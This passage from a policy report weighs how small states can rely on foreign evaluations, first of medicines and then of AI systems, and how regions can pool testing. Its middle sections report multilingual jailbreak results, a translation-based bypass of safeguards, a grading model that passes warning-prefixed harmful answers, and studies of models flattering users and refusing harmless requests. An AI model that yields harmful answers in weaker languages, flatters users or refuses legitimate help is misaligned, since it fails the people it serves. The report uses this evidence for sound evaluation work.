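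The project's own staff did many of the first-round abridged reviews, and the researchers assumed that each of those took 12 hours. The researchers also left out clinical reviews, saying reliance had worked less well there, so the savings come from the work best suited to reliance. The project had resources that a weaker regulator would lack, including about $2.7 million for external assessors. Outside funders supported most of these assessors.

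Neither study by Danks and colleagues measured safety, for example by comparing recalls, side effects or mistakes between drugs that took the short route and drugs that took the long one. The South African evidence is therefore only about time and money. It is reasonable to expect little difference in safety, since a large agency had already reviewed the short-route drugs in full.

### One evaluator for many states

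Many countries have no regulator that could carry out even an abridged review of a complicated product. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. WHO acts as a shared evaluator for these countries through its prequalification programme, which began in 1987 to guide UNICEF's vaccine purchases and took on medicines in 2001 because of HIV. WHO assesses the company's file, checks the factory and publishes a list of products that pass, which had more than 1,700 entries by the end of 2025.

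WHO has no legal power over drug companies, and WHO (2018) notes that it "cannot be considered as a regulatory body". Companies still apply for WHO prequalification because UNICEF, the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi have largely limited their purchases to products that WHO has prequalified or that a highly rated regulator has approved. A company that wants to sell them HIV drugs therefore has a strong commercial reason to open its files. A poor country's health ministry could not create that incentive on its own.

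A product on the list still needs national approval. Under WHO's collaborative registration procedure, WHO shares its assessment in confidence with a national regulator, if the manufacturer consents, and the regulator makes its own decision. In late 2025, WHO reported that national regulators had registered 38 diagnostic products this way in an average of 71 days. *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026) reports that registering a new product in sub-Saharan Africa has historically taken four to seven years. The two figures cover different products and probably different stages of the process, so the true gain is smaller than the difference between them.

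WHO also relies on other regulators. According to its *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025), if a stringent regulator has approved a medicine, WHO can prequalify it through a route that amounts to recognition of that approval. A single review by the European Medicines Agency may therefore be the basis for WHO's listing and then for dozens of national approvals.

### Objections from regulators, and some replies

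The most common worry is dependence. If the EMA misses a fault, every country that relied on it misses it too. A shared evaluator can also run short of money, and WHO's prequalification department says that upheaval at WHO in 2025 disrupted its funding and long-term planning. WHO's answer to the worry about dependence is that a relying regulator stays sovereign and can list several reference authorities. The South African assessors who rewrote the instructions for most of those 50 drugs were clearly using their own judgment. But their regulator had a budget of about $21 million and could hire assessors from Zimbabwe, Ghana and Tanzania. A regulator with two pharmacists may have the same legal right to disagree but never be able to use it, so in practice its reliance becomes recognition.

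Some regulators fear that people who only read other people's assessments will never learn to make their own, and Keyter and colleagues found this among the barriers that regulators reported. The South African assessors disagreed, saying that the foreign reports taught new colleagues how to assess a drug, how to write a report and which questions to put to a company. These assessors had volunteered for the project, so their opinion probably leans towards reliance. It is also somewhat reassuring that by October 2025 nine African regulators had reached one of the top two of WHO's four maturity levels, several of them while also reviewing drugs jointly with neighbouring states. This doesn't prove that reliance helped them, but it can't have stopped them from reaching those levels.

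The hardest objection to answer is that the reference authority may be slow, or may never evaluate the product a country needs. WHO prequalified the first mpox vaccine only in September 2024, after outbreaks had begun and nearly two years after Europe and North America started using it. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo blame a small core staff that depends on consultants. Speed varies by product, though. According to GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, WHO met 16 of its 18 performance targets for medicines in 2023 but only 5 of 10 for diagnostic tests, partly because of the pandemic.

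Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. By one estimate, prequalified products make up only about a tenth of WHO's list of essential medicines, and few are for chronic diseases such as diabetes. The EMA has been able to assess drugs for use outside Europe since 2004, but only 12 new products have received a positive opinion that way, among them the malaria vaccine RTS,S. The Swiss regulator has a similar procedure, which companies have used once. WHO can change its own priorities, but a small state can do little to change the EMA's beyond asking.

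### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Reliance works for medicines because certain conditions usually hold, and some of them don't hold for AI.

| Condition | Medicines | AI systems | What a buyer could arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is identical | Usually | Sometimes for the model, rarely for the finished system | A contract that names the tested version and lists every difference |
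| The full report is available | Often not | Rarely | The vendor supplies it in confidence |
| The product stays fixed | Mostly | No | Notice of changes and a right to delay them |
| The evaluator has authority | Yes, or large buyers back it | Seldom | Purchasing rules shared by many buyers |
| Someone watches for harm after approval | Yes, though weakly in many countries | Seldom | Regular local checks |

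AI systems do worst on identity, only partly because the models change. WHO counts intended use as part of sameness. An AI safety institute might test whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, while the ministry wants to know how often the benefit system wrongly refuses disabled people. Even if the vendor uses exactly the model the institute tested, the institute tested it for a different purpose. The vendor has also added its own instructions, filters and a version of the country's eligibility rules, none of which the institute has seen.

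A foreign benefits agency that uses the same application would be a much better reference authority than a safety institute. Its rules would still differ from the ministry's, and so would its applicants' language, which could affect the application's performance as climate can affect a tablet's stability. The ministry could require the vendor, as a regulator requires a drug company, to declare which version the foreign agency tested and everything that has changed since. The three officials could then focus their own tests on the differences.

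Full evaluation reports are hard to get for medicines too. With AI, a full report may describe ways round the system's safeguards, and developers have commercial secrets to protect. If the ministry wrote to foreign evaluators one by one, it would probably do no better than South Africa did. It has a better chance with the vendor, which wants the contract and can ask its own customers and suppliers for their reports. The terms could follow WHO's procedure, in which the company consents to sharing the report and the regulator promises to keep it confidential. If the vendor can't provide a report, the ministry will at least know that before it signs the contract.

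A medicine has to stay roughly as it was when approved, because a company needs permission to change the recipe or the factory. Even so, companies in South Africa submitted versions with changes that the reference authority had not yet approved, and assessors lost time working out which version they were reviewing. An AI system can change every week. The closest precedent for relying on evaluations of a product that changes this often is medical devices, for which IMDRF (2026), a forum of device regulators, has written a guide to reliance that also covers changes after approval.

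Besides the advance notice that Shareef recommends, the ministry can ask for the right to stay on the old version for some months, and for a commitment from the vendor to run a fixed set of past applications through each new version. If any of the decisions change, a caseworker can look into why. Staying on the old version is only a temporary solution, because developers retire old models, and an old version may have security holes that the update was meant to close.

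Authority determines what an evaluator gets to see. A drug company gives the EMA its whole file because it can't sell the drug in the EU without approval. AI safety institutes depend on developers for access, and developers don't need approval to release a model, even from the EU's AI Office. Since EU law will let the vendor of a benefit system assess its own system, the vendor's signed declaration may be the only assessment of the ministry's system in Europe, even after December 2027.

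Prequalification suggests a way round this. WHO has no legal power over companies either, but they submit their files because large buyers insist on it. Development banks and donors pay for many digital government projects in poorer countries. If they agreed to fund only systems that an independent body had tested, vendors would have a reason to submit to testing. The funders would need a body capable of doing the tests, and WHO's experience suggests that it would need more than a small core staff. One ministry can't bring this about, but it can ask its donors to.

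Regulators watch medicines after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Doctors report suspected reactions, and regulators pool the reports. The software for collecting them costs South Africa's regulator only $5,000 a year in licence fees. AI has no monitoring system of comparable reach, but monitoring is the one condition that the ministry can largely meet without anyone else's permission. Its caseworkers can recheck a random sample of refusals every few months. The ministry also needs a contract clause that obliges the vendor to tell it within days when another customer finds a serious error.

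## Whether foreign AI test results hold at home

Suppose the vendor of the benefit system hands over a report of careful testing done abroad. The three officials still have to decide what they can learn from it about their own applicants. A test result transfers if it still holds when the language, the country's laws or the use is different. Medicines regulators face a similar question when a tablet tested in Denmark is sold in the tropics, but they have decades of experience to draw on.

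A foreign AI test result can fail to hold at home because the system's safeguards are weaker there. For example, a chatbot that refuses in English to explain how to forge a medical certificate may explain it in the local language. The foreign testers may also have left out a harm that matters locally, such as a system treating applicants worse when their surnames reveal their caste. And a system can behave identically in two countries but do more damage in the one that lacks the caseworkers, postal service or appeal tribunal that the foreign testers took for granted.

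### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of whether safeguards hold across languages, run by the safety institutes or equivalent offices of Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

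The institutes started from 699 English prompts on five subjects: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). They produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. Singapore's institute then put the prompts to both models, and a third model labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes read the answers in their own languages and labelled them again. Where the two labels differed, the human label counted.

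One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. More than 80 per cent of the mismatches with English came from differences in the model's answers rather than in how strictly readers judged them.

Some results were much worse than the averages. On jailbreaking, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same subject, far more than the typical gap between languages. A Kenyan buyer would have gained more from picking the right model than from knowing how models generally do in Kiswahili. On privacy, the best of the other languages scored higher than English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

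The automated judge was less reliable than the people. It disagreed with them on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of digital text, so the problem is not confined to low-resource languages, which have little digital text and in which developers train and test models less. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what condition the hair should be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reader thought it encouraged the user. Officials who receive a foreign report should therefore ask whether people or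 an automated judge labelled the answers.

The exercise's organisers acknowledge several weaknesses. Most results come from a single run per language, and in most languages only a few people read the answers. The models are also old by now, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page about the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), first appeared in February 2025. Some prompts made no sense outside the country they came from. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to tempt the model into breaching that copyright was a request for something legal.

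### Who sits in the network

The institutes belong to a network founded in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to reflect a new focus on how to test AI. Kenya is the only developing country in the network, as Dias notes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI. She puts the 2025 budgets of the American and British institutes at $82 million and $65 million. India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety was about $2 million.

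Membership does not give a country the right to examine companies' private models. Institutes that see these models before release do so under voluntary arrangements with the developers, as Orembo (2026) explains in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa who is helping to draft Kenya's AI policy, thinks that states outside the network lose the chance to test foreign systems and to shape the safety agenda. The loss of influence over the agenda seems more certain than the loss of testing. Both models in the language exercise were open-weight, and the organisers published the prompts and testing software, so any government can rerun it. But the organisers chose languages in which at least one member had fluent staff. Members later jointly tested AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks, for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity,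 according to the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

### What newer tests add

A single researcher can now run a rough version of such a test. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The experiment took about two hours on one consumer computer. The model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba, so Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests because they measured ability rather than safety. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3 per cent) in the other five languages.

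The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A translation program produced the prompts, and a small filter model labelled the answers. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the highest Yoruba figure. The filter belongs to the Llama Guard family, which tends to miss harmful requests in African languages, so it may have missed harmful answers too. It may also have labelled some gibberish as unsafe. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 trials. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they respond to the same 75 requests in five translations, so chance would probably produce such a gap more often.

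The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from *AfriGuard* (2026). Azime, Alabi and colleagues built scenarios for particular African countries and wrote harmful and harmless requests for each one, and native speakers checked the work. They compared models' answers in English with those in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Another model scored the answers out of 100 for how they handled the risk and for the quality of the language.

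| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open-weight) | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap is about 2 points for the best commercial model and 44 for the small open one. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the winner and may favour its style. Because of the cost, the researchers scored only some models' answers and left out the companies' most powerful models. Even so, the table suggests that safety gaps are shrinking in commercial products but remain very large in the cheap models that a regional vendor is likely to build on.

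The language scores matter as much. Azime and colleagues found many answers that were unhelpful only because they were incoherent. A tester who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will conclude that the model is safe. But when someone asks the benefit system how to appeal, an incoherent answer does as much harm as a wrong one.

It is less clear why safeguards weaken. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, and researchers can subtract the average list for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference, r, is a direction associated with refusing. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) computed the same difference, q, for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then measured how much of r was present in q, as (r·q)/(r·r). The ratio was under 10 per cent in 11 of 12 pairings of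 a language with a model, and slightly negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27 per cent.

The study measured internal activity in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, not their answers. A model might refuse in Hausa through an internal process that it doesn't use in English. The results also fit poorly with Gaikwad's experiment. The refusal signal survived best in Swahili, but Gaikwad found that a Llama model of about the same size gave eight unsafe answers in Swahili, as many as in Bengali and more than in Yoruba. The study might explain weak safeguards, but officials can't use it to predict how a system will behave.

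A model that does well in one low-resource language may not do well in another, so a good result in Tamil should not reassure an official in Laos. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, gave six open models a user's claim, often false or harmful, and two prepared replies, and computed which reply each model assigned the higher probability. All six favoured agreeing with the user more often in five languages that are almost absent from training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used ones, with gaps of 11 to 36 points. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did as well in the 14 languages of the middle group, such as Hindi and Tamil, as in the widely used ones, but it had the largest gap in the other five.

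### Harms that the testers left out

All the gaps so far concern harms that somebody thought to test for. Gaikwad's main argument is that more thorough testing cannot reveal a harm missing from the test's list. The medical precedent is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In a 2020 study, Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal. Hospitals had used the device for decades, and more tests on light-skinned volunteers would not have exposed the problem.

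A common AI test for biased answers similarly omits caste, though it covers nine other characteristics, including race, religion and disability. Dias reports that researchers adapting the test for India had to remove or rewrite question templates, pay people to check that the templates made sense there, translate them into seven languages, have translators correct the translations and devise new scoring methods before running any experiments.

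*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from local harms instead. It used questions that 155 health workers, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other specialists had written for a Google-led project in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them. From each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate translated everything into ten African languages. The researchers then asked 15 models which conversations broke the rules. Eight of the models were filters that companies place around a chatbot to catch unsafe content.

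On a scale where 100 is perfect, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 98 in English and 81 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. Llama 3.3 fell from 99 to 77, and the largest filter, gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, fell from 95 to 52. All the larger models did better when only the conversations were in the African language and the rules stayed in English. With English rules, gpt-oss-safeguard 120B scored 81. An office that writes its own rules for such a filter should probably write them in English.

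Some of the loss may come from bad translation rather than from the models. Four volunteers read 20 items each in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and the researchers used their answers to set a quality threshold for every other language. They had to drop Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because the machine translations scored close to zero. Machine translation is the cheapest way to test a model, but it fails for speakers of languages like Tumbuka, who are also likely to have the weakest safeguards.

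### When the office cannot act on the answer

Orembo separates the risks of what a model can do from those that arise after an institution starts using it. She argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume that courts, data protection authorities and the press will make sure a published report has consequences. The same report achieves much less where nobody can act on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly refuses payments to 4 per cent of applicants in each of two countries. In the first, three quarters of these people appeal and soon get their money, which leaves 1 per cent of applicants without it. In the second, the appeals office is a day's journey away and only one in eight of them appeals successfully, which leaves 3.5 per cent without it. A foreign test would show the same error rate in both countries, but the lasting harm is three and a half times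 as great in the second.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that testers should examine the system together with the office that uses it. They work for Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems, so they have an interest in governments and donors paying for more audits. Their cases are still persuasive. They assessed a landslide warning system in Rwanda and point out that such a system is only as useful as the state's ability to get a warning to a village and rescue people there.

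Their most detailed case is a model that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Its developers reported 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. But the model predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families, because that was the outcome it could predict best, and many abused children never come to the authorities' attention. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and alerts for the 5 per cent of children rated riskiest caught 73 per cent of them. In a district of 100,000 children, these figures imply about 5,000 alerts to find 219 of the 300 children who would be separated. Whether that helps anyone depends on how many home visits the local office can make, which the 0.94 score does not measure.

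Officials will rarely find an audit from a country like their own. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The institution that commissioned the audit of the children's model never released that audit.

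### Findings that probably do hold everywhere

A small state can accept foreign test results on dangerous capabilities more safely than any others. A model that can find a security hole in banking software can do so wherever a criminal uses it, and the criminal will use whichever language works best, usually English. So Britain's findings about whether a model can help someone break into a network or make a dangerous pathogen also apply in Nauru, which gains nothing by repeating the tests. The damage still depends on local defences, as the earlier example of the two hospital systems showed.

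Results from safeguard tests may not carry over even between configurations of the same model. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. A test of what one can do is good evidence about the other, but a test of what one refuses to do may not be. Officials reading an institute's results need to know which configuration it tested.

A finding that a model can do something also transfers better than a finding that it cannot, because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may not have tried hard enough, or may have tried only in English. Gaikwad cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time by translating requests into other languages. Those weaknesses have probably been reduced since. But as long as any remain, a criminal anywhere can translate a request into the language with the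 weakest safeguards and translate the answer back, so rich countries would also benefit from better safeguards in languages such as Yoruba.

Failures in foreign tests are generally more likely to hold at home than passes. All ten models whose answers Azime and colleagues scored were less safe in African languages than in English. There are exceptions, such as the privacy results in the joint exercise, but a system that often fails in English is unlikely to do better in Twi. The ministry can reasonably reject a system because it failed a foreign test. A system that passes should only move on to local checks, in line with the rule for reliance in medicine that the home country still makes the decision.

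### What a small state can check itself

Dias advises governments to start with a national assessment of AI risks that draws on sociologists, historians and the communities affected. That is sensible for a country like Brazil, but it could occupy a three-person unit for a year. A smaller version would ask three questions about each finding in the foreign report:

- Would the result change with the applicants' language, the country's law or the way the office works? If not, the ministry can accept it.
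- If the result were wrong, would it hurt many people, or hurt a few in ways that nobody could undo?
- Can caseworkers recognise a mistake without knowing how the model works?

The ministry should first test problems for which the answer to all three questions is yes. Wrongful refusals and wrong answers about appeal deadlines qualify. Help with making weapons does not, because the answer to the first question is no. The third question rules out work the unit can't afford. Stanford researchers tested 30 models on 42 sets of tasks, which Dias reports took $38,001 in fees for the closed models and 19,500 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

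Translating existing tests has become very cheap. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used AI to translate seven test sets, about 2,100 items, into 11 languages. They projected a total cost of $97 with one model and $145 with a better one, or roughly $9 to $13 a language. Hiring people who can check the translations costs far more. Some of the models refused to translate harmful requests, and others dropped parts of conversations. After the automatic checks, 1.2 per cent of the items were still in English. If nobody notices, the local safeguards will look as good as the English ones on those items, because they still test the model in English. A government whose people speak one of AfriGuard's ten languages can skip much of this work, since AfriGuard's researchers have published about 1,000 checked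 test prompts for each.

Public test sets don't contain disability claims, so the ministry needs its own test. The most informative one may be to run the same cases in both the local language and English. Officials could take 200 past applications, remove the names, and prepare each in both languages. Caseworkers would then need to read only the cases in which the decision changes. Suppose 14 decisions change, and in 12 of them the system refuses the local-language version and approves the English one. If language made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Such a result would be good evidence that the system disadvantages applicants who use the local language. If none of the 200 decisions changes, the share of all cases in which language affects the decision is very probably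 below 1.5 per cent.

This test cannot detect mistakes that the system makes in both languages, so it does not replace the regular recheck of refusals. It should not raise new data protection problems, because the vendor would process such files anyway. Data protection is harder for outside testers. Dias reports that a research organisation in Kenya had to adopt costly methods that keep data in place, because local and regional laws restrict data transfers.

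For the chat window, caseworkers could write down 100 questions that people ask at the counter, including some with slang and some that mix two languages. Officials would put each question to the system three times, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Two native speakers would then label every answer as right, wrong, incoherent or a needless refusal, which would take each of them ten hours at two minutes an answer. Needless refusals get their own label because models can refuse too much as well as too little. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen2.5 7B refused harmless ones in all 11 languages. A system that won't discuss suicide with someone claiming benefit for depression has failed, even though the refusal might pass a safety test.

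An automated judge could save some of those hours once the ministry has compared its ratings with people's on about 50 answers. The joint exercise suggests checking answers that begin with a warning especially carefully. Free software for running such tests includes Inspect, from Britain's institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, but someone on the staff needs to know a little programming.

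An official can check the office without software by following 20 refused applicants and recording whether each one received the letter, understood it and knew how to appeal, and how long an answer took. If half of them never learned that they could appeal, the human reviewer specified in the contract protects far fewer people than one would expect from the foreign report.

When testing is too difficult, Dias suggests checking the supplier's organisation and the expertise of its staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are more sceptical, because the main international certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's procedures and not what its systems do. They are right that a certificate can't replace the test with 200 applications, but it may be better than nothing when the ministry can't examine a foreign developer's model at all. Light assessments can also find faults cheaply. Galdon Clavell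 and Magaard's team carried out 13 in Africa and Asia with the German development agency GIZ. For a Ugandan project that estimates coffee harvests from photographs, they recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the data and removing farmers' identities before publication. The team has published its method for others to use.

The ministry should negotiate a contractual right to test the system and publish the results before the first test, while the vendor still wants the deal. It should keep the 200 applications and 100 questions secret, because a vendor that has seen them can tune the system to pass.

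## Sharing rules and experts with neighbouring states

Testing the benefit system would take the ministry's caseworkers away from their normal work, and a ministry in a neighbouring country may be about to run almost the same tests on the same product. States can reduce this duplication by pooling, which means sharing experts, tests or decisions through a common body. Pooling also gives them more control than relying on a foreign authority's assessment, because they choose together what to test and can cover harms or languages that the foreign testers left out.

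### How much states can share

Regional cooperation can range from a shared document to a shared regulator. Who makes the final decision matters most to the ministry.

| What the states share | Who decides | Existing example | What it would mean for the benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common text | Each state | Southeast Asia's voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics | Several ministries put the same clauses in their contracts |
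| Experts | Each state | The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority, which advises five national regulators | One tester works for several ministries |
| Assessments | Each state, after reading the same report | Joint medicines review in southern Africa | One evaluation and several separate decisions |
| The decision itself | The common body | The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, which licenses banks for eight governments | A regional board approves or rejects the system for everyone |

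The central bank's members are all tiny, so small states can hand a decision to a common body. But deeper sharing isn't always better. A regional board ruling on benefit systems would have to learn several countries' benefit laws and might overrule an elected minister. A joint finding that the system misreads Creole would be useful everywhere and would not reduce any government's authority.

### Why sharing should pay

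Much of the cost of evaluating a system doesn't depend on how many states use the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough evaluation of the benefit system costs $300,000 in specialists' time and computing, which the members split equally. Each country spends another $40,000 to check the system against its own law, forms and offices, plus $3,000 per partner on meetings, translation and paperwork. With n members, each one pays 300/n + 40 + 3(n − 1), in thousands of dollars.

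| Members | Cost to each member |
|---|---|
| 1 | $340,000 |
| 2 | $193,000 |
| 4 | $124,000 |
| 10 | $97,000 |
| 15 | $102,000 |

Costs are lowest with ten members, but four neighbours get almost 90 per cent of the possible saving. Beyond ten, each new partner adds more in meeting costs than it contributes. With different figures, the best number would be higher or lower, but most of the saving would still come from the first few partners, so a few good partners matter more to a small state than a continent-wide group.

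The saving also depends on members wanting the same product at about the same time. If only two of the four are buying a benefit system this year, the other two have no reason to pay, and the cost to each buyer goes back up to $193,000.

Experts are scarce as well as expensive. A ministry with three technical staff can't dedicate one to security, one to software testing and one to procurement. If four such ministries each lend one person to a joint team, those four can specialise, and every ministry keeps two people at home. But the regional body may pay better and hire away the only official in a country who can understand its reports. Skilled people already leave the Caribbean in large numbers, according to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026), though its estimates go back to research that the International Monetary Fund published in 2006.

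Bargaining power is the weakest part of the argument for the smallest blocs. Craig Ramlal, who chaired the task force, said at the July 2026 launch of its report that Caribbean markets may be small individually but have scale together, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. But the English- and Dutch-speaking Caribbean has only about 7.1 million people, fewer than London, and a developer in California could lose all of them as customers with little effect on its business.

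The vendor of a benefit system has more reason to negotiate, because four government contracts may be a large part of its business. Joint buying has worked in the eastern Caribbean, where small states have bought medicines together since the 1980s at lower prices than they could get alone. Southeast Asia's bloc is the world's fifth-largest economy, large enough for any AI company to take seriously, but its AI safety network is voluntary and members have no duty to negotiate through it.

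### What three regions have agreed on AI

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members, ranging from Singapore to Timor-Leste. Its leaders adopted a declaration creating an AI Safety Network in October 2025. The network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, and it supports two existing groups of ASEAN officials. The leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

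MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes how Malaysia proposed the network, led the feasibility study and offered to host a permanent secretariat. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the proposal in January 2026, and Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council had expected the secretariat to open early in 2026, directed by a council of senior officials from the member states.

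The network has since had to compete for ministers' attention. At their May 2026 summit, the leaders welcomed a proposed hub to help small firms use AI and a shared computing facility open to all members. The safety network does not appear in the economic section of the summit statement (ASEAN, 2026). The facility delivers 4.2 petaflops, roughly the output of a hundred leading AI chips from a few years ago. Researchers in Laos or Cambodia could use it to run safety tests on small open-weight models, which they may have no other way to do, but it is too small to train a leading model.

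ASEAN's members also signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026, which they expect to take effect early in 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Most of it concerns trade, payments, data and digital identity, and cooperation on AI is one of about ten subjects it covers.

The Caribbean started later and has been more open about what it lacks. Ministers responsible for telecommunications set up the Caribbean AI Taskforce for one year to recommend AI policies that the region could share. Its 36 members came from governments, companies, universities and international organisations and served in a personal capacity, according to Ramlal's *Caribbean AI Taskforce Final Report on AI Harmonization*. The task force published its report in July 2026 and its mandate ended. The regional ministers' council responsible for technology has recognised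 the work as important, which is much weaker than adopting it.

The Caribbean AI Task Force points out that the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of 15 members, has no collective AI instrument of any kind, whereas even the Arab League has a charter on AI ethics. Its main proposals are for shared institutions and standards:

- a regional framework based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with minimum standards for transparency, risk classes and government purchasing;
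- oversight by an existing regional body, since policies last longer in institutions that already survive changes of government;
- joint risk assessments that no single member could afford;
- tests of how systems perform in Caribbean languages and dialects before governments use them;
- one Caribbean position in the UN's talks on AI.

The advice to use an existing body is good for states this small, because a new agency would need a director, an office and a treaty before it tested anything. The candidates are the telecommunications union that set up the task force, the Caribbean Development Bank and the region's crime and security agency. None of them specialises in testing software, so whichever was chosen would still have to find testers, and the states would save only the cost of a building and lawyers.

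The task force also advises governments to try AI first in low-risk public services, such as answering routine questions, and to leave decisions about benefits until later. Following this advice, the ministry in the example could buy the chat window now, share what it learns with its neighbours, and put off the part of the system that refuses people benefits.

The task force deliberately left out costs, budgets and financing plans, arguing that these belong to the institutions that will carry out the work. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet publicly taken on these tasks, and the task force itself found that Caribbean plans usually stall because they lack costing and ownership.

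The African Union has the largest membership and the loosest arrangement. Its Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024 for the years up to 2030. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, governments are mostly meant to write national strategies, set up institutions and find money. The strategy does not require members to pass laws, and it does not create a regulator.

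The most prominent follow-up came at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, where African governments backed a declaration proposing an Africa AI Council and a fund with a target of $60 billion in public, private and charitable money. Several of the national strategies that Iida and colleagues counted in sub-Saharan Africa are older than the continental strategy, so it can't have prompted all of them.

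None of the three schemes has brought a state to the stage in the table's third row, where several governments read the same assessment of a product.

### What pulls shared arrangements apart

Agreements among many states tend to go only as far as the least willing member will accept. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members pay equal shares of its secretariat's budget, so what the poorest member can afford limits what the others can spend through the secretariat. One would expect such rules to produce something like a voluntary network.

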